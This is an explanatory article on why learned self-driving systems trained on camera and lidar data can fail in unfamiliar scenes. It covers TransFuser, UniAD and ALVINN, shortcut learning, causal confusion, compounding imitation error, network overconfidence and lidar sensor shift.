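# Black-box perception in self-driving cars: how well systems trained on video and lidar cope with new situations

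## What is a learned driving system, and why is it called a black box?

A self-driving car uses software to turn sensor readings into steering, braking and acceleration. The main sensors are cameras and, on many vehicles, lidar, which measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses and produces a cloud of 3D points. For decades, engineers wrote most of the rules that linked readings to actions. In a learned driving system, some or all of those rules come from a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values called weights. A training program sets the weights using recorded driving. Critics call such systems black boxes. They argue that these systems drive well in scenes like those in the recordings used to train them but unpredictably in other scenes, and that nobody can list the troublesome scenes in advance.

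### From sensors to a path

Suppose a car is driving along a two-way street and a delivery van has stopped in its lane. *TransFuser* (Chitta, Prakash and colleagues, 2022) describes a research system for the CARLA driving simulator whose design is simple enough to follow from input to output.

Three cameras together produce one wide image, 704 pixels by 160, in which the back of the van is a pale patch. The lidar points go into a grid that shows the street from above, covering 32 metres ahead of the car and 16 metres to each side in squares 12.5 centimetres across. Each square holds two counts, one for points at or below ground level and one for points above it, so the van appears as a row of squares with high counts of points above ground level. Another layer of the grid marks the next goal point on the route.

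Two convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image, turn the picture and the grid into increasingly coarse maps of features. At several stages a transformer mixes the two maps. For each position, it calculates a similarity score with every other position in both maps, then adds in a blend of their features, weighted by the scores. This lets a distant traffic light in the picture affect the features for a patch of road in the grid. The network then reduces each map to 512 numbers and adds the two lists together.

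The last stage receives only those 512 numbers and the goal position. None of the numbers has a label such as "van" or "gap in oncoming traffic". Further layers reduce them to 64, and a small recurrent network, which works in steps and carries a memory from one to the next, outputs four waypoints, each as a shift from the one before. Two conventional controllers then use the spacing of the waypoints to set the throttle and brake, and their direction to set the steering. Waypoints bunched together will stop the car behind the van, while waypoints that bend left will take it round.

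Once the car stops, a learned network may never set off again, because cars that are standing still in the training data mostly stay still. Chitta and colleagues had to write a rule by hand to deal with this. After 55 seconds without movement, the controller makes the car creep forward for a second and a half, unless lidar points appear in a small rectangle in front of it. If the van were close ahead, lidar points would appear in that rectangle and the car would stay where it was.

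### How training sets the weights

TransFuser learns by imitation learning, which means training a system to reproduce what human or expert drivers did in recorded situations. Its expert was a rule-based program with access to the simulator's own data on every vehicle. The recordings came to 228,000 frames, or about 32 hours at two frames a second. For each frame the training program compares the network's four waypoints, $w_t$, with the four that the expert's path supplies, $w_t^{*}$, and adds up the differences:

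$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{t=1}^{4} \lVert w_t - w_t^{*} \rVert_1$$

This sum is the loss. A procedure called backpropagation calculates, for every weight, whether a small increase or a small decrease would lower the loss. The program slightly adjusts each weight in that direction and repeats this over the data many times, so that the average loss falls.

The average error across all frames matters here. Suppose 200 of the 228,000 frames show a blocked lane, and the network's error on them is ten times its error elsewhere. Reducing the error on those frames to the ordinary level would lower the average by less than 1 percent. A situation that never occurs in the recordings has no effect on the average.

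The training distribution is the range of situations in the training data and how often each occurs. A situation is out-of-distribution if the training data contain few or no examples of it. A distribution shift is a difference between the situations in the training data and those in which the system is used. Driving also has a long tail, meaning very many kinds of situation that are each rare but together common enough to matter.

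A low loss is an open-loop result, since it compares the system's output with a recording. In closed-loop testing, the system drives and its actions affect what it faces next, so small errors can put the car in positions the expert never visited. On long simulated routes with dense traffic, Chitta and colleagues measured a closed-loop driving score of 47 out of 100 for TransFuser, compared with 77 for the expert it had copied.

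Imitation is often followed by a second phase of training. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes how developers use reinforcement learning in this phase. The system tries out actions, largely in simulation, and training strengthens those that earn rewards for safe and smooth driving. Developers can deliberately add rare scenes, but they first have to think of them or find them in their fleet's records.

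### Modular and end-to-end designs

A modular system splits driving into separately built stages, usually perception, prediction, planning and control. On the street with the van, perception would output a box labelled as a stationary vehicle 25 metres ahead. Prediction would predict that the box stays there. Planning, often a body of hand-written rules, would choose between waiting and pulling out, and control would turn that choice into steering and braking. An engineer can read the messages passed between the stages to find out why the car stopped. However, the stages may contain neural networks, so a modular car can have an unreadable perception stage feeding a readable planner.

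*End-to-end Autonomous Driving* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2023) describes drawbacks of the modular design. Each stage is trained towards its own target, such as detection accuracy, which may not match safe and comfortable driving. Errors also carry over from one stage to the next, and later stages don't receive information that earlier ones lost. For example, if perception has no category for a worker waving traffic round the van, the planner never receives the gesture.

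The alternative, end-to-end training, trains one system jointly from sensor input to planned path, so that all its parts adjust to serve the final driving output. In its simplest form, the network goes directly from sensor data to a path without labeled intermediate results, such as a box around the van. The engineer can examine only the input, the path and the many numbers inside the network.

Hu, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving*, built UniAD, a system that trains end to end but has separate parts for separate tasks. It combines images from several cameras into one feature map seen from above. One part detects and tracks other road users, another marks lanes and crossings, another forecasts several possible paths for each road user, and another predicts which squares of ground will be occupied. A planner then outputs waypoints. The parts pass each other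 lists of numbers called queries, so training can use errors in the plan to correct earlier parts, back to the camera stage. Hu and colleagues trained the tracking and mapping parts first, for six passes through the data, and then everything together for twenty. Each part also decodes its numbers into something a person can look at, such as a box or a lane line, so an engineer could check whether UniAD had tracked the van and whether it had forecast that the van would stay still.

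These readable outputs only partly explain the plan. UniAD's planner also draws directly on the overhead feature map, and Hu and colleagues report that the planned path can remain reasonable when the tracking part has missed an object. This makes it harder to infer the plan from the boxes. The occupancy output does affect the path directly, because a final calculation shifts the path away from squares marked as filled. TransFuser trains with side tasks that produce depth, pixel labels, a road map and vehicle boxes, but the stage that produces the waypoints takes none of these as input.

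Chen and colleagues state explicitly that "end-to-end" does not always mean a single opaque block. In *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), Guan, Liu and colleagues call the term overloaded because it now covers everything from camera-to-steering networks to systems with maps, object lists and safety filters. The label also doesn't reliably indicate how commercial cars are designed. Waymo's *Demonstrably safe AI for autonomous driving* (2025) describes a model in which training signals run end to end, but objects and road layout are still available as structured outputs. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* took that disclosure as evidence that the two rivals' designs are more alike than their reputations suggest.

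Newer systems build on models that other developers trained for general purposes. Some reuse pretrained features, which are numerical descriptions of images computed by a large network trained on general data. A vision-language-action model builds on a language model. It takes images and outputs a driving action, and it can also produce text. Engineers can read this text, but a fluent sentence about a van does not show that the car braked because of the van.

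### From ALVINN to the 2020s

Learned driving systems predate the self-driving car industry. *ALVINN* (Pomerleau, 1989) described a network that steered a converted Chevrolet van at Carnegie Mellon University. The network took a camera image of 30 by 32 pixels and a coarser image from a laser range finder, passed them through 29 intermediate units, and chose among 45 steering directions. After training on 1,200 simulated road images, it drove a 400-metre path through woods, in sunny weather, at half a metre per second. Pomerleau wrote that "the data, not the programmer" determined which image features mattered. He saw this as an advantage, because half an hour of training had matched many months of hand development. He also warned that a network would perform poorly if its training examples lacked variety, and reported that replacing the laser input with a constant, obstacle-free image made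 no noticeable difference to the driving. *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* (Pomerleau, 1990) reduced the training to under five minutes of watching a human drive.

A team at the chipmaker NVIDIA revived the approach in 2016 with far more data and computing power. In *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016) describe how they collected about 72 hours of human driving and trained DAVE-2, a convolutional network with 250,000 weights, to turn a single camera image into a steering command. On a typical drive in New Jersey, DAVE-2 steered 98 percent of the time, not counting lane changes and turns from one road to another. Carmakers followed in the 2020s. Tesla released version 12 of its Full Self-Driving software in 2024. According to the release notes, quoted in Electrek's *Tesla finally releases FSD v12, its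 last hope for self-driving*, one end-to-end network replaced over 300,000 lines of C++ code for driving on city streets. Tesla made the same change to the rest of its driving software at the end of September 2024, according to Fortune (2025).

### What "black box" means

People who call a driving system a black box may mean that nobody wrote its rules, that nobody can read them, or that nobody can predict where it will fail. These complaints often occur together, but they are distinct.

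Nobody writes the rules that a learned system follows. Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, observes that developers choose the architecture, the learning algorithm and the learning environment, but typically not the weights, and so do not fully determine how the system solves its problem. This is also what makes learned systems useful, since training can find solutions that no engineer would have thought of. Nobody instructed DAVE-2 to detect the edges of roads, but when Bojarski and colleagues plotted the output of its first layers for a picture of an unpaved road, the outline of the road was clearly visible.

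A stronger claim is that nobody can read the rules, even though an engineer can print out every weight. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) calls this a trivial kind of transparency, because the weights can be inspected but there are too many to take in. Zednik adds that weights interact nonlinearly, so even someone who knows their values can hardly predict what a given input will produce. In MIT Technology Review's *If a Driverless Car Goes Bad We May Never Know Why*, Karl Iagnemma, founder of the robotaxi startup nuTonomy, described the product of end-to-end training as "a fairly inscrutable function".

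Modern driving networks are called black boxes in large part because they are too big for anyone to interpret by looking at their weights. ALVINN had only roughly 36,600 connections, and Pomerleau could draw the weights of one intermediate unit and recognise a filter for the left edge of a road. That unit came from a network trained on roads of varying width. Training on roads of a single width produced units that responded to whole roads instead, so the drawings also showed how the choice of data had shaped the rule the network learned.

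Opacity also depends on the observer. For Zednik, a system is opaque only to a particular person who lacks the knowledge needed to explain its behaviour. A regulator investigating a crash has little use for individual weights and might only need to know which features of the scene mattered. A system that is unreadable to someone today could therefore become readable with better methods, but two obstacles would remain. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) argues that the learning process is itself opaque, and that full access to its mechanism does not explain why training arrived at one function rather than another. Outsiders also face trade secrecy, which *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026), following Burrell, lists among the sources of opacity.

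On the road, the most important complaint about these systems is that nobody can say where they will fail. Philip Koopman, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon, gave an early version of this complaint in IEEE Spectrum's *Why AI Makes It Hard to Prove That Self-Driving Cars Are Safe*. Suppose a company trains a car to avoid pedestrians using people in orange safety shirts. The network may learn to detect the color orange instead of arms and legs. Orange would then be a shortcut, a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data without being the reason for it. Koopman also gives the subtler example of a car trained in summer, when nobody wore a hat, so its training data included no pedestrians in hats.

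Being unreadable is different from being unpredictable. Hand-written planners are readable but still run into cases their programmers never considered. Conversely, *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* discusses the view that people can establish that a black box is reliable without understanding its inner workings. People do this with drugs whose mechanism is unknown.

### The argument in premises

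Laid out in steps, the black-box argument runs as follows.

1. Training constrains a network's behaviour only on data like the training data.
2. Roads keep supplying situations that are unlike the training data.
3. Nobody can inspect the learned rule to find out what it will do in those situations.
4. Therefore nobody can foresee the system's failures or put a bound on them.

The NVIDIA team trained DAVE-2 only on frames in which the driver was staying in lane. That training did not determine what the network would do if a stopped van blocked the lane, which happens on real roads. The network's 250,000 weights contain no written rule that someone could look up.

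Several recent sources make versions of this argument. *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* (2026) states that competence on familiar routes does not carry over to rare ones, and *DriveSafer* (2026) that strong average benchmark scores mask a long tail of catastrophic failures. Waymo (2026) warns of "black box failures" in pure end-to-end systems and has added an independent check to its own system. Srikanth Thirumalai, a Waymo vice president, made a similar case against rivals' reliance on single end-to-end systems in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026). Waymo sells the alternative, so its claims warrant some skepticism. Nebot and Berrio Perez disagree, arguing that models trained on whole fleets' driving generalise better to novel scenes because they have met so many more situations. If they are right, fewer situations will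 be unfamiliar to these models as the training data grow.

The conclusion also goes further than the premises support. A company that cannot list the dangerous scenes might still measure how often its cars fail and put an upper limit on that rate, provided that next year's roads resemble the ones it measured on. Similarly, an insurer can price fire insurance without knowing which house will burn down. The argument therefore needs a further premise, that testing cannot establish what inspection cannot. Koopman partly allowed for this objection, suggesting that a company with 10 billion trouble-free simulated miles could argue that the scenes it had missed must be uncommon.

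Companies can also address the second premise directly. They confine a car to an operational design domain, meaning the places, roads, speeds and weather in which it is meant to operate, so that it meets fewer strange situations. For those that remain, many driverless cars can request help from a human at a distance, which is called remote assistance. This works only if the car can detect that it needs help.

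Different evidence bears on each step of the argument. To test the premise that training constrains behaviour only on similar data, we can look at how networks fail in new scenes, whether lidar's direct measurement of distance protects against these failures, and how much driving worsens when experimenters change a scene. This premise may hold more for some designs than others, so it helps to compare end-to-end systems with systems built from separate modules and with models that reason in words. To test the premise that roads keep producing unfamiliar situations, we can use the records of driverless cars and studies of whether more driving data closes the gap between training and the road. Attempts to get a warning of failure from a network's internal signals test the premise that nobody can inspect the rule it learned. The final step, that failure is unbounded because nobody knows the rule,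 depends on whether testing can establish safety in situations nobody has tried.

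## Why can a network that passes its tests fail on a new scene?

The black-box argument starts from the premise that training constrains a network only on data like the training data. This follows from how developers train and test networks. They usually shuffle their recordings, set some aside as a test set, and train the network to lower its average error on the rest. They then measure its error on the test set, which resembles the training data because both come from the same recordings.

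D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, treat a good score on such a test as a guarantee about average performance on future data from the same distribution. In symbols, the guarantee concerns

$$R_P(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\,[\ell(f(x),y)],$$

where $f$ is the network, $x$ a scene, $y$ the right action, $\ell$ the error and $P$ the training distribution. Suppose a network always gets blocked lanes wrong and everything else right. If one training scene in 10,000 shows a blocked lane, its average error is 0.0001 and it passes. In a district full of roadworks, where one scene in 20 shows a blocked lane, the same network has an average error of 0.05, which is 500 times higher.

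### Shortcuts

Besides failing in rare scenes, a network can get the right answer in common scenes for the wrong reason. Suppose the recordings contain 1,000 scenes with a blocked lane, and the human driver changes lane in all of them. A warning sign is present in 990 of them, and there are no signs where the lane is clear. A network could learn to recognise the obstruction, or it could learn the rule "sign means change lane". The sign rule is wrong in only 10 of the blocked-lane scenes, or 1 percent. It does about as well on a test set from the same recordings, because signs are just as common there. Without the signs, it fails in all 1,000 scenes.

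The sign would then be a shortcut, like the orange shirts in Koopman's example. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, demonstrated the effect by training a small network to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout, but did no better than chance when the shapes appeared elsewhere, because it had learned to use their position. Shape would also have fitted the training pictures, as would the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller, so nothing in the data showed which rule the experimenters intended.

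The same thing happens with real images. Geirhos and colleagues cite networks that recognise cows on grass but not on a beach. They also cite a pneumonia detector that had learned to identify which hospital an X-ray came from, for example from a metal token in the image, and used the pneumonia rate there to make its predictions.

Training doesn't correct the sign rule, even though ten scenes contradict it, for a reason given in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (Li, Kumar and Pathak, 2025). Once the network fits the other 990 scenes confidently, their loss is close to zero and they hardly change the weights. Only the ten exceptions still produce sizeable corrections, and a large network can memorise them one by one. Training error can then fall to zero without the network learning what a blocked lane looks like.

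Jaeger, Chitta and Geiger (2023), in *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models*, found a shortcut of this kind in TransFuser, the simulator-trained system whose last stage receives the position of the next goal point. These points lie in the centre of the lane, about 30 metres apart on average. They were puzzled that TransFuser and similar systems completed long routes so reliably without being trained to recover from steering errors. To investigate, they trained a second version that received a command, such as "turn right at the next intersection", instead of the goal point. It completed 56 percent of the average route, compared with 84 percent for the version with the goal point.

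They then forced the cars out of their lane and found that the planned paths headed for the nearest goal point. The expert in the training data always drives through these points, so steering towards them fits the data. Steering towards a close point brings the car back to the middle of the lane, but if the point is round a corner, the car cuts the corner. At night, in a town that was not in the training data, this took TransFuser into the opposing lane.

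TransFuser also produces a road map as a side output, and in that scene the map was quite accurate. The necessary information was in the network, but the path didn't follow it. Jaeger and colleagues suspected the step that averages each feature map over its whole area, because averaging discards where things are. Replacing that step with one that preserves location information raised route completion to 93 percent and roughly halved collisions with static objects.

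That didn't eliminate the shortcut. In *LEAD*, Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues (2025) found that when the goal point lay in the next lane, the improved system steered aggressively towards it and ignored hazards in the way. They blame two features of the design. A single point gives too little information about a manoeuvre such as a lane change, and the network received the point late, in a small recurrent stage after most of the scene processing. Feeding the point in earlier and removing that stage raised the driving score on long routes from 34 to 41, and supplying three points instead of one raised it a little more. However, the cars also left their routes more often after the changes, because the shortcut had been steering them back to the next point.

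### Causal confusion

Some misleading cues are consequences of the driver's own actions. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. A network that sees the dashboard can achieve a low training error by braking whenever the light is on. On the road, the light stays off until the car brakes, so the network fails to brake for a pedestrian. An identical network trained with the dashboard masked would drive better, despite having less information, because it would have to use the pedestrian as its cue.

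Few developers would leave such a light in view, but the car's own recent motion plays much the same role. In most recorded driving, the driver's last action is a good predictor of the next one. A network given past observations can therefore learn to repeat the previous action, a widespread form of causal confusion that *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls the copycat problem. TransFuser's tendency to stay still once it has stopped fits this pattern.

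de Haan and colleagues reproduce results from an experiment in a near-photorealistic video game, in which one network received the car's past positions and an otherwise identical one did not. The network with the history predicted the expert's held-out actions better (a perplexity of 0.83 against 0.99, where lower is better). When it drove, it covered about half the distance, needed more than twice as many interventions and had nearly twice as many collisions. The counts of interventions and collisions varied widely, but all three measures point the same way, and a developer choosing by test error would have picked the worse driver.

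*Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* (2025) describes the same tendency in recent end-to-end systems as "drive by inertia". Such systems fail when the car's past motion is a poor guide to what it should do next, for example when a child runs into the road.

A network can score well on some current benchmarks without seeing the cars, pedestrians or signals in front of it. *Driving on Memory* (Löwens, Funke and Condurache, 2026) replaced a driving network's view of the scene with stored image features from earlier drives at the same spot, along with the car's current speed, acceleration and navigation command. On NAVSIM, a benchmark that scores four-second plans, the network still got 91.1, compared with 93.7 for the same design with cameras. The paper found that the car's initial motion often indicated the right plan, because the human driver had already begun to brake.

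Driving without cameras worked much less well on Bench2Drive, where the network drives whole routes in a simulator and starts from a standstill. The network scored 34.7 without cameras and 61.0 with them. Networks with cameras may still respond to traffic, but a high NAVSIM score doesn't show whether they do.

de Haan and colleagues propose a remedy. They train one network that can run with any subset of its inputs switched off, and then find out which subset leads to good behaviour, either by asking the expert about situations where the versions disagree or by letting them drive. With the dashboard light, an experimenter could switch it on and see whether the expert brakes. Both approaches require something that a fixed set of recordings doesn't contain.

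### Underspecification

D'Amour and colleagues found that two networks trained in the same way on the same data often fail in different places, which suggests that misleading cues aren't the whole explanation. They call a training process underspecified when it can produce many different networks that do equally well on the standard test.

The simplest example is an epidemic. Early on, infections grow at a rate of $\beta - 1/D$, where $\beta$ is the rate at which an infected person infects others and $D$ is how long the infection lasts. The growth rate is 0.2 per day both when $\beta = 0.3$ per day and $D = 10$ days and when $\beta = 0.4$ per day and $D = 5$ days. Early case counts are not enough to tell the two epidemics apart, but the first peaks at about twice the height of the second.

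Networks have millions of parameters, so two networks can fit the same recordings in different ways. Suppose that warning signs and traffic cones always appear together in the recordings. One network may come to rely on the signs and another on the cones, depending on their random starting weights. They will get the same test score but behave differently when a road crew puts out cones without a sign.

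D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 image-recognition networks that differed only in the random seed, the number that fixes the chance elements of training. On the standard test, the networks averaged 75.9 percent accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same pictures, they averaged 19.7 percent, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, more than 20 times larger. A network's score on the standard test did little to predict its score on the pixelated pictures. On photographs of everyday objects in unusual settings, two networks from the group gave different answers about half the time, compared with a quarter of the time on ordinary photographs of the same kinds of object.

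Larger networks pretrained on far more images did much better, averaging 55.5 percent on the pixelated pictures. But their scores still diverged when contrast was sharply reduced, with a standard deviation of 1.9 points, compared with 0.1 on the standard test.

There is less evidence from driving. Jaeger and colleagues trained each of their designs three times with different random seeds. Their reproduction of TransFuser averaged a driving score of 39 in unfamiliar towns, with a standard deviation of 9. Part of that spread probably comes from the simulator, where even the same network's scores vary from one run to the next.

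### Compounding error

The failures described so far could also occur in a network that only labels photographs, but a driving network affects which images it receives next. *An Invitation to Imitation* (Bagnell, 2015) describes a network that steers slightly differently from the human, so the car leaves the centre of the road. The next image looks unlike most of the training images, which makes another error more likely, and the car drifts towards the edge, where the network has had almost no training.

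Suppose a drive consists of $T$ decisions, each costing at most 1, and that the network disagrees with the expert with average probability $\varepsilon$ in the situations the expert meets. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that the bound on the resulting cost grows with the square of $T$.

1. Until its first mistake, the network is exactly where the expert would have been, so its error rate there is the one measured in training. The chance that it makes a mistake at some point in the drive is therefore at most $\varepsilon T$.
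2. After that mistake, the car may be somewhere the recordings don't cover. Training puts no limit on the error rate there, so in the worst case every remaining step goes wrong, at a cost of at most $T$.
3. The expected extra cost is at most the product of the two:

$$J(\hat\pi) - J(\pi^*) \;\le\; \varepsilon T \times T \;=\; \varepsilon T^2,$$

where $J(\hat\pi)$ is the expected total cost when the network drives and $J(\pi^*)$ the cost when the expert does. Counting only the steps that remain after the mistake would roughly halve the figure when errors are equally likely at every step, but it would still grow with the square of $T$.

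Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed a way round this called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". The network drives, and the expert records what he or she would have done in each situation it reaches. The developers add those situations and answers to the training set, retrain the network on everything collected so far, and repeat the process.

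Now $\varepsilon$ measures the error rate in situations that the network itself gets into, so step 2 no longer applies. Over $T$ decisions, the network makes $\varepsilon T$ mistakes on average. If each mistake adds at most $u$ to the cost, the extra cost is at most $u\varepsilon T$, plus a term that doesn't grow with $T$. When the cost counts disagreements with the expert, $u$ is 1.

With $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and $T = 100$, the bound for plain imitation is 10 and the main term for DAgger is 0.1. With $T = 1{,}000$, they are 1,000 and 1. The bound of 1,000 is uninformative because it equals the maximum possible for a drive of 1,000 steps.

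The improvement depends on mistakes being recoverable. If one wrong turn of the wheel leaves the car where even the expert couldn't recover, $u$ can be as large as $T$ and the improvement disappears. The $\varepsilon$ may also be higher than before, because the network has to handle a wider range of situations.

Bagnell concludes that "one cannot learn to drive a car simply by watching someone else do it". He reports that plain imitation failed three or four times per lap in a racing game, and that extra training data never made it as reliable as DAgger, which soon reached almost zero failures with the same number of examples.

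Counting mistakes makes sense when the choice is left or right, but a steering angle is continuous, and a network's angle is nearly always off by a little. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that in this setting errors can grow exponentially with the number of steps. This can happen even in systems that damp out disturbances on their own, if the learned policy is smooth and deterministic. In their simulations, policies did better when they committed to several actions at a time or sampled actions from a learned distribution. They also found that plain imitation avoids the exponential growth if the expert's data are sufficiently spread out around the usual path.

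Jaeger and colleagues tried something similar in practice. They added training images from a camera shifted and rotated at random, with the path adjusted to match, so that the network saw how to get back from positions the expert never occupied. Collisions with static objects fell from 0.55 to 0.10 per kilometre. They also explain that compounding error had seemed absent from these systems because the goal-point shortcut was resetting the steering error about every 30 metres.

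### Why confidence misleads

These failures would matter less if networks reported low confidence in unfamiliar scenes, because the car could then slow down or request help. A classification network calculates a score for each category and converts the scores into shares that add up to 100 percent. The largest share is the usual measure of confidence, but it is designed to show how far the top category is ahead of the others, not whether the object is unfamiliar. A network trained to recognize only cars, cyclists and pedestrians has to divide the full 100 percent among them even when the object is a horse-drawn carriage.

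Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) showed in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that ReLU networks, a very common type, are almost always confident about inputs far from their training data. These networks are built from units that pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero, so the score for each category is made up of linear functions that each cover one region of inputs. Far enough out in any given direction, a single linear function applies, so the gap $g$ between two scores generally keeps growing with distance. With two categories, the confidence is $1/(1+e^{-g})$, so a gap of 1 gives 73 percent, a gap of 3 gives 95 percent and a gap of 6 gives 99.8 percent.

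This result applies only loosely to cameras. Pixels have a maximum brightness, and *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) points out that confidence cannot become arbitrarily high when inputs are bounded. A strange street scene is also mostly ordinary road with one thing that doesn't belong, so it is not "far away" in the sense of the proof.

An experiment by D'Amour and colleagues is closer to the situation on the road. They compared two networks for detecting eye disease that differed only in their random seed. On images from the four types of camera used in training, confidence tracked accuracy in nearly the same way for both networks. On images from a fifth type, the relationship between confidence and accuracy differed markedly between the two. Checking a network's confidence on familiar data therefore doesn't show that it will be reliable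 on new data.

Training can reduce some of this overconfidence. Hein and colleagues trained networks to give low confidence on inputs far from their training data, and *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds an extra category that scores highest on such inputs. Neither method is designed for an ordinary street with one odd object in it, which is harder for detectors of unfamiliar input to catch.

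A network's confidence is still useful. Jaeger and colleagues had their network assign a confidence to each of several target speeds. The car had 0.83 collisions with vehicles per kilometre when it used the average of those speeds, weighted by confidence, compared with 1.25 when it used the most likely speed.

### When do networks avoid these failures?

These mechanisms show that failure is possible, but they don't show that it is common. The $\varepsilon T^2$ bound describes the worst case, and on most roads a small steering error is easy to correct. Researchers who study shortcuts choose conditions likely to expose them. When D'Amour and colleagues changed only the brightness of their pictures, the standard deviation across the 50 networks was 0.3 points, far below the 2.4 for pixelation.

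A new place is not necessarily a new situation for the network. Löwens and colleagues removed all the Pittsburgh scenes from a camera-based network's training data and tested it in Pittsburgh. It scored 42.7, slightly above the 39.0 of a network that had trained there. We can only find out how often learned rules fail on real roads by measuring it.

Recent theory does narrow down when shortcuts win. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) derives a condition under which a network learns the misleading cue faster than the real feature early in training:

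$$\beta^s(2\alpha - 1) > \beta^c.$$

Here $\beta^s$ and $\beta^c$ are the strengths of the cue and of the real feature, and $\alpha$ is the share of examples in which the cue gives the right answer. If warning signs are right 99 percent of the time, the factor in brackets is 0.98, and the network relies on the sign when it is only slightly stronger than the obstruction as a feature. If signs are right only 60 percent of the time, the factor is 0.2, and the sign would have to be five times as strong. This suggests developers should look for scenes that contain either a blocked lane or a warning sign, but not both. The proof covers a simplified model, so the numbers are only a guide.

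Collecting more of the same data may not be enough. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) studies small networks learning a rule that depends on two features together, neither of which is useful alone. It proves that an amount of data that is enough to learn the rule is no longer enough once a simpler cue accompanies the right answer. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (2025) studies robots trained on many pooled datasets and traces their shortcuts to a lack of variety within each dataset and large differences between datasets. A self-driving fleet would have the same problem if all its snow footage came from one city. Doubling the footage from every city would leave snow just as closely linked to that city's road markings.

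Changing what the network has to learn can help more. Li and colleagues tested generative classifiers, which learn what pictures in each category look like and then choose the category that makes a given picture most likely. Such a network has to model the whole picture, so it can't rely on the background alone. One test used photographs of birds in which the background usually matches the species' habitat. On the hardest group of pictures, the generative classifier got 79 percent right, compared with 32 percent for standard training. It was also more accurate on the hardest data in the other four tests, although in one of them, which used online comments, its ordinary accuracy was lower, at 80 percent compared with 91. None of the tests involved driving, and the image version has to run the network many times for each decision, which would be a drawback in a moving car.

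It is less clear that adding a language model solves the problem. *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) found that driving models with a language component can reason correctly in text but then plan using learned associations with the wording of their input. *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026) says it is unclear whether these models' better driving scores come from causal reasoning or from new language-based shortcuts.

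Most of these remedies work best when the developer already knows which cue is misleading. A developer who suspects that warning signs are the misleading cue can collect scenes without them, but *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) notes that it is still unclear which correlations a network will pick up in training. It also found that shortcuts are spread throughout the network, so engineers have no single layer to inspect or repair. Early layers mostly encode the misleading cue, while later layers mostly lose the real feature.

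## Does lidar avoid the problem?

Lidar seems to avoid many learned shortcuts because it measures distance, which a camera system has to infer. An object's height in an image is proportional to its real height divided by its distance. A car 1.5 metres high and 30 metres away therefore fills as many rows of pixels as a 0.75-metre-high picture of a car on a poster 15 metres away. To tell them apart, a camera network relies on what it has learned about car sizes, road surfaces and movement. Lidar measurements show that the poster is flat and 15 metres away.

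Lidar also supplies its own light. *Can BEV Perception Gracefully Degrade under Sensor Failures?* (2026) simulates night by changing only the camera images. To simulate low sun, it adds glare to the images but only a few noisy points to the lidar scan.

However, a lidar scan is a list of points, with no record of which belong to a pedestrian and which to a hedge. In most systems, a neural network called a detector turns the points into labelled boxes. It learns from scans labelled by people, which come from one kind of sensor in one set of places. The detector can fail to put a box around an obstacle even when the scan contains dozens of points from it.

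### Beams and mounting

The number of lidar points on an object falls quickly with distance. *Beyond the Snowflakes* (Yang and Bos, 2026) reports that the 64-beam lidar used for KITTI, a well-known set of German recordings, takes readings about 0.4 degrees apart vertically and 0.17 degrees apart horizontally. At 25 metres, a pedestrian 1.7 metres tall and half a metre wide returns about 65 points. At 50 metres the gaps between points are twice as wide in both directions, which leaves about 16 points, and at 100 metres about 4 remain. A sensor with half as many beams over the same angle would halve these numbers, so when a detector trained on one sensor runs on another, pedestrians may look different from those in its training data.

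Where the sensors sit on the vehicle matters too. In *Domain Adaptation for Different Sensor Configurations in 3D Object Detection*, Tanaka, Tan and Yamashita (2025) compared lidar scans from two vehicles in the same region of Japan, labelled by the same rules. A robotaxi had a 128-beam lidar on its roof and smaller ones around it, while a bus had lidars at its front, rear and front corners. They scored detectors by mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a detector finds more real objects and reports fewer false ones. On the bus's scans, a detector trained on the robotaxi's scans scored 53.1, while one trained on the bus's scored 62.0.

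The loss varied by type of object. For pedestrians, the robotaxi's detector scored 65.0, slightly better than a detector trained on both vehicles. For buses, it scored 36.4, compared with 86.6 for the detector trained on both. Further training on a tenth of the labelled bus data raised the overall score to 61.8, so a company that knows about this kind of shift can fix it with fairly little new labelled data. Labels produced by another network didn't help.

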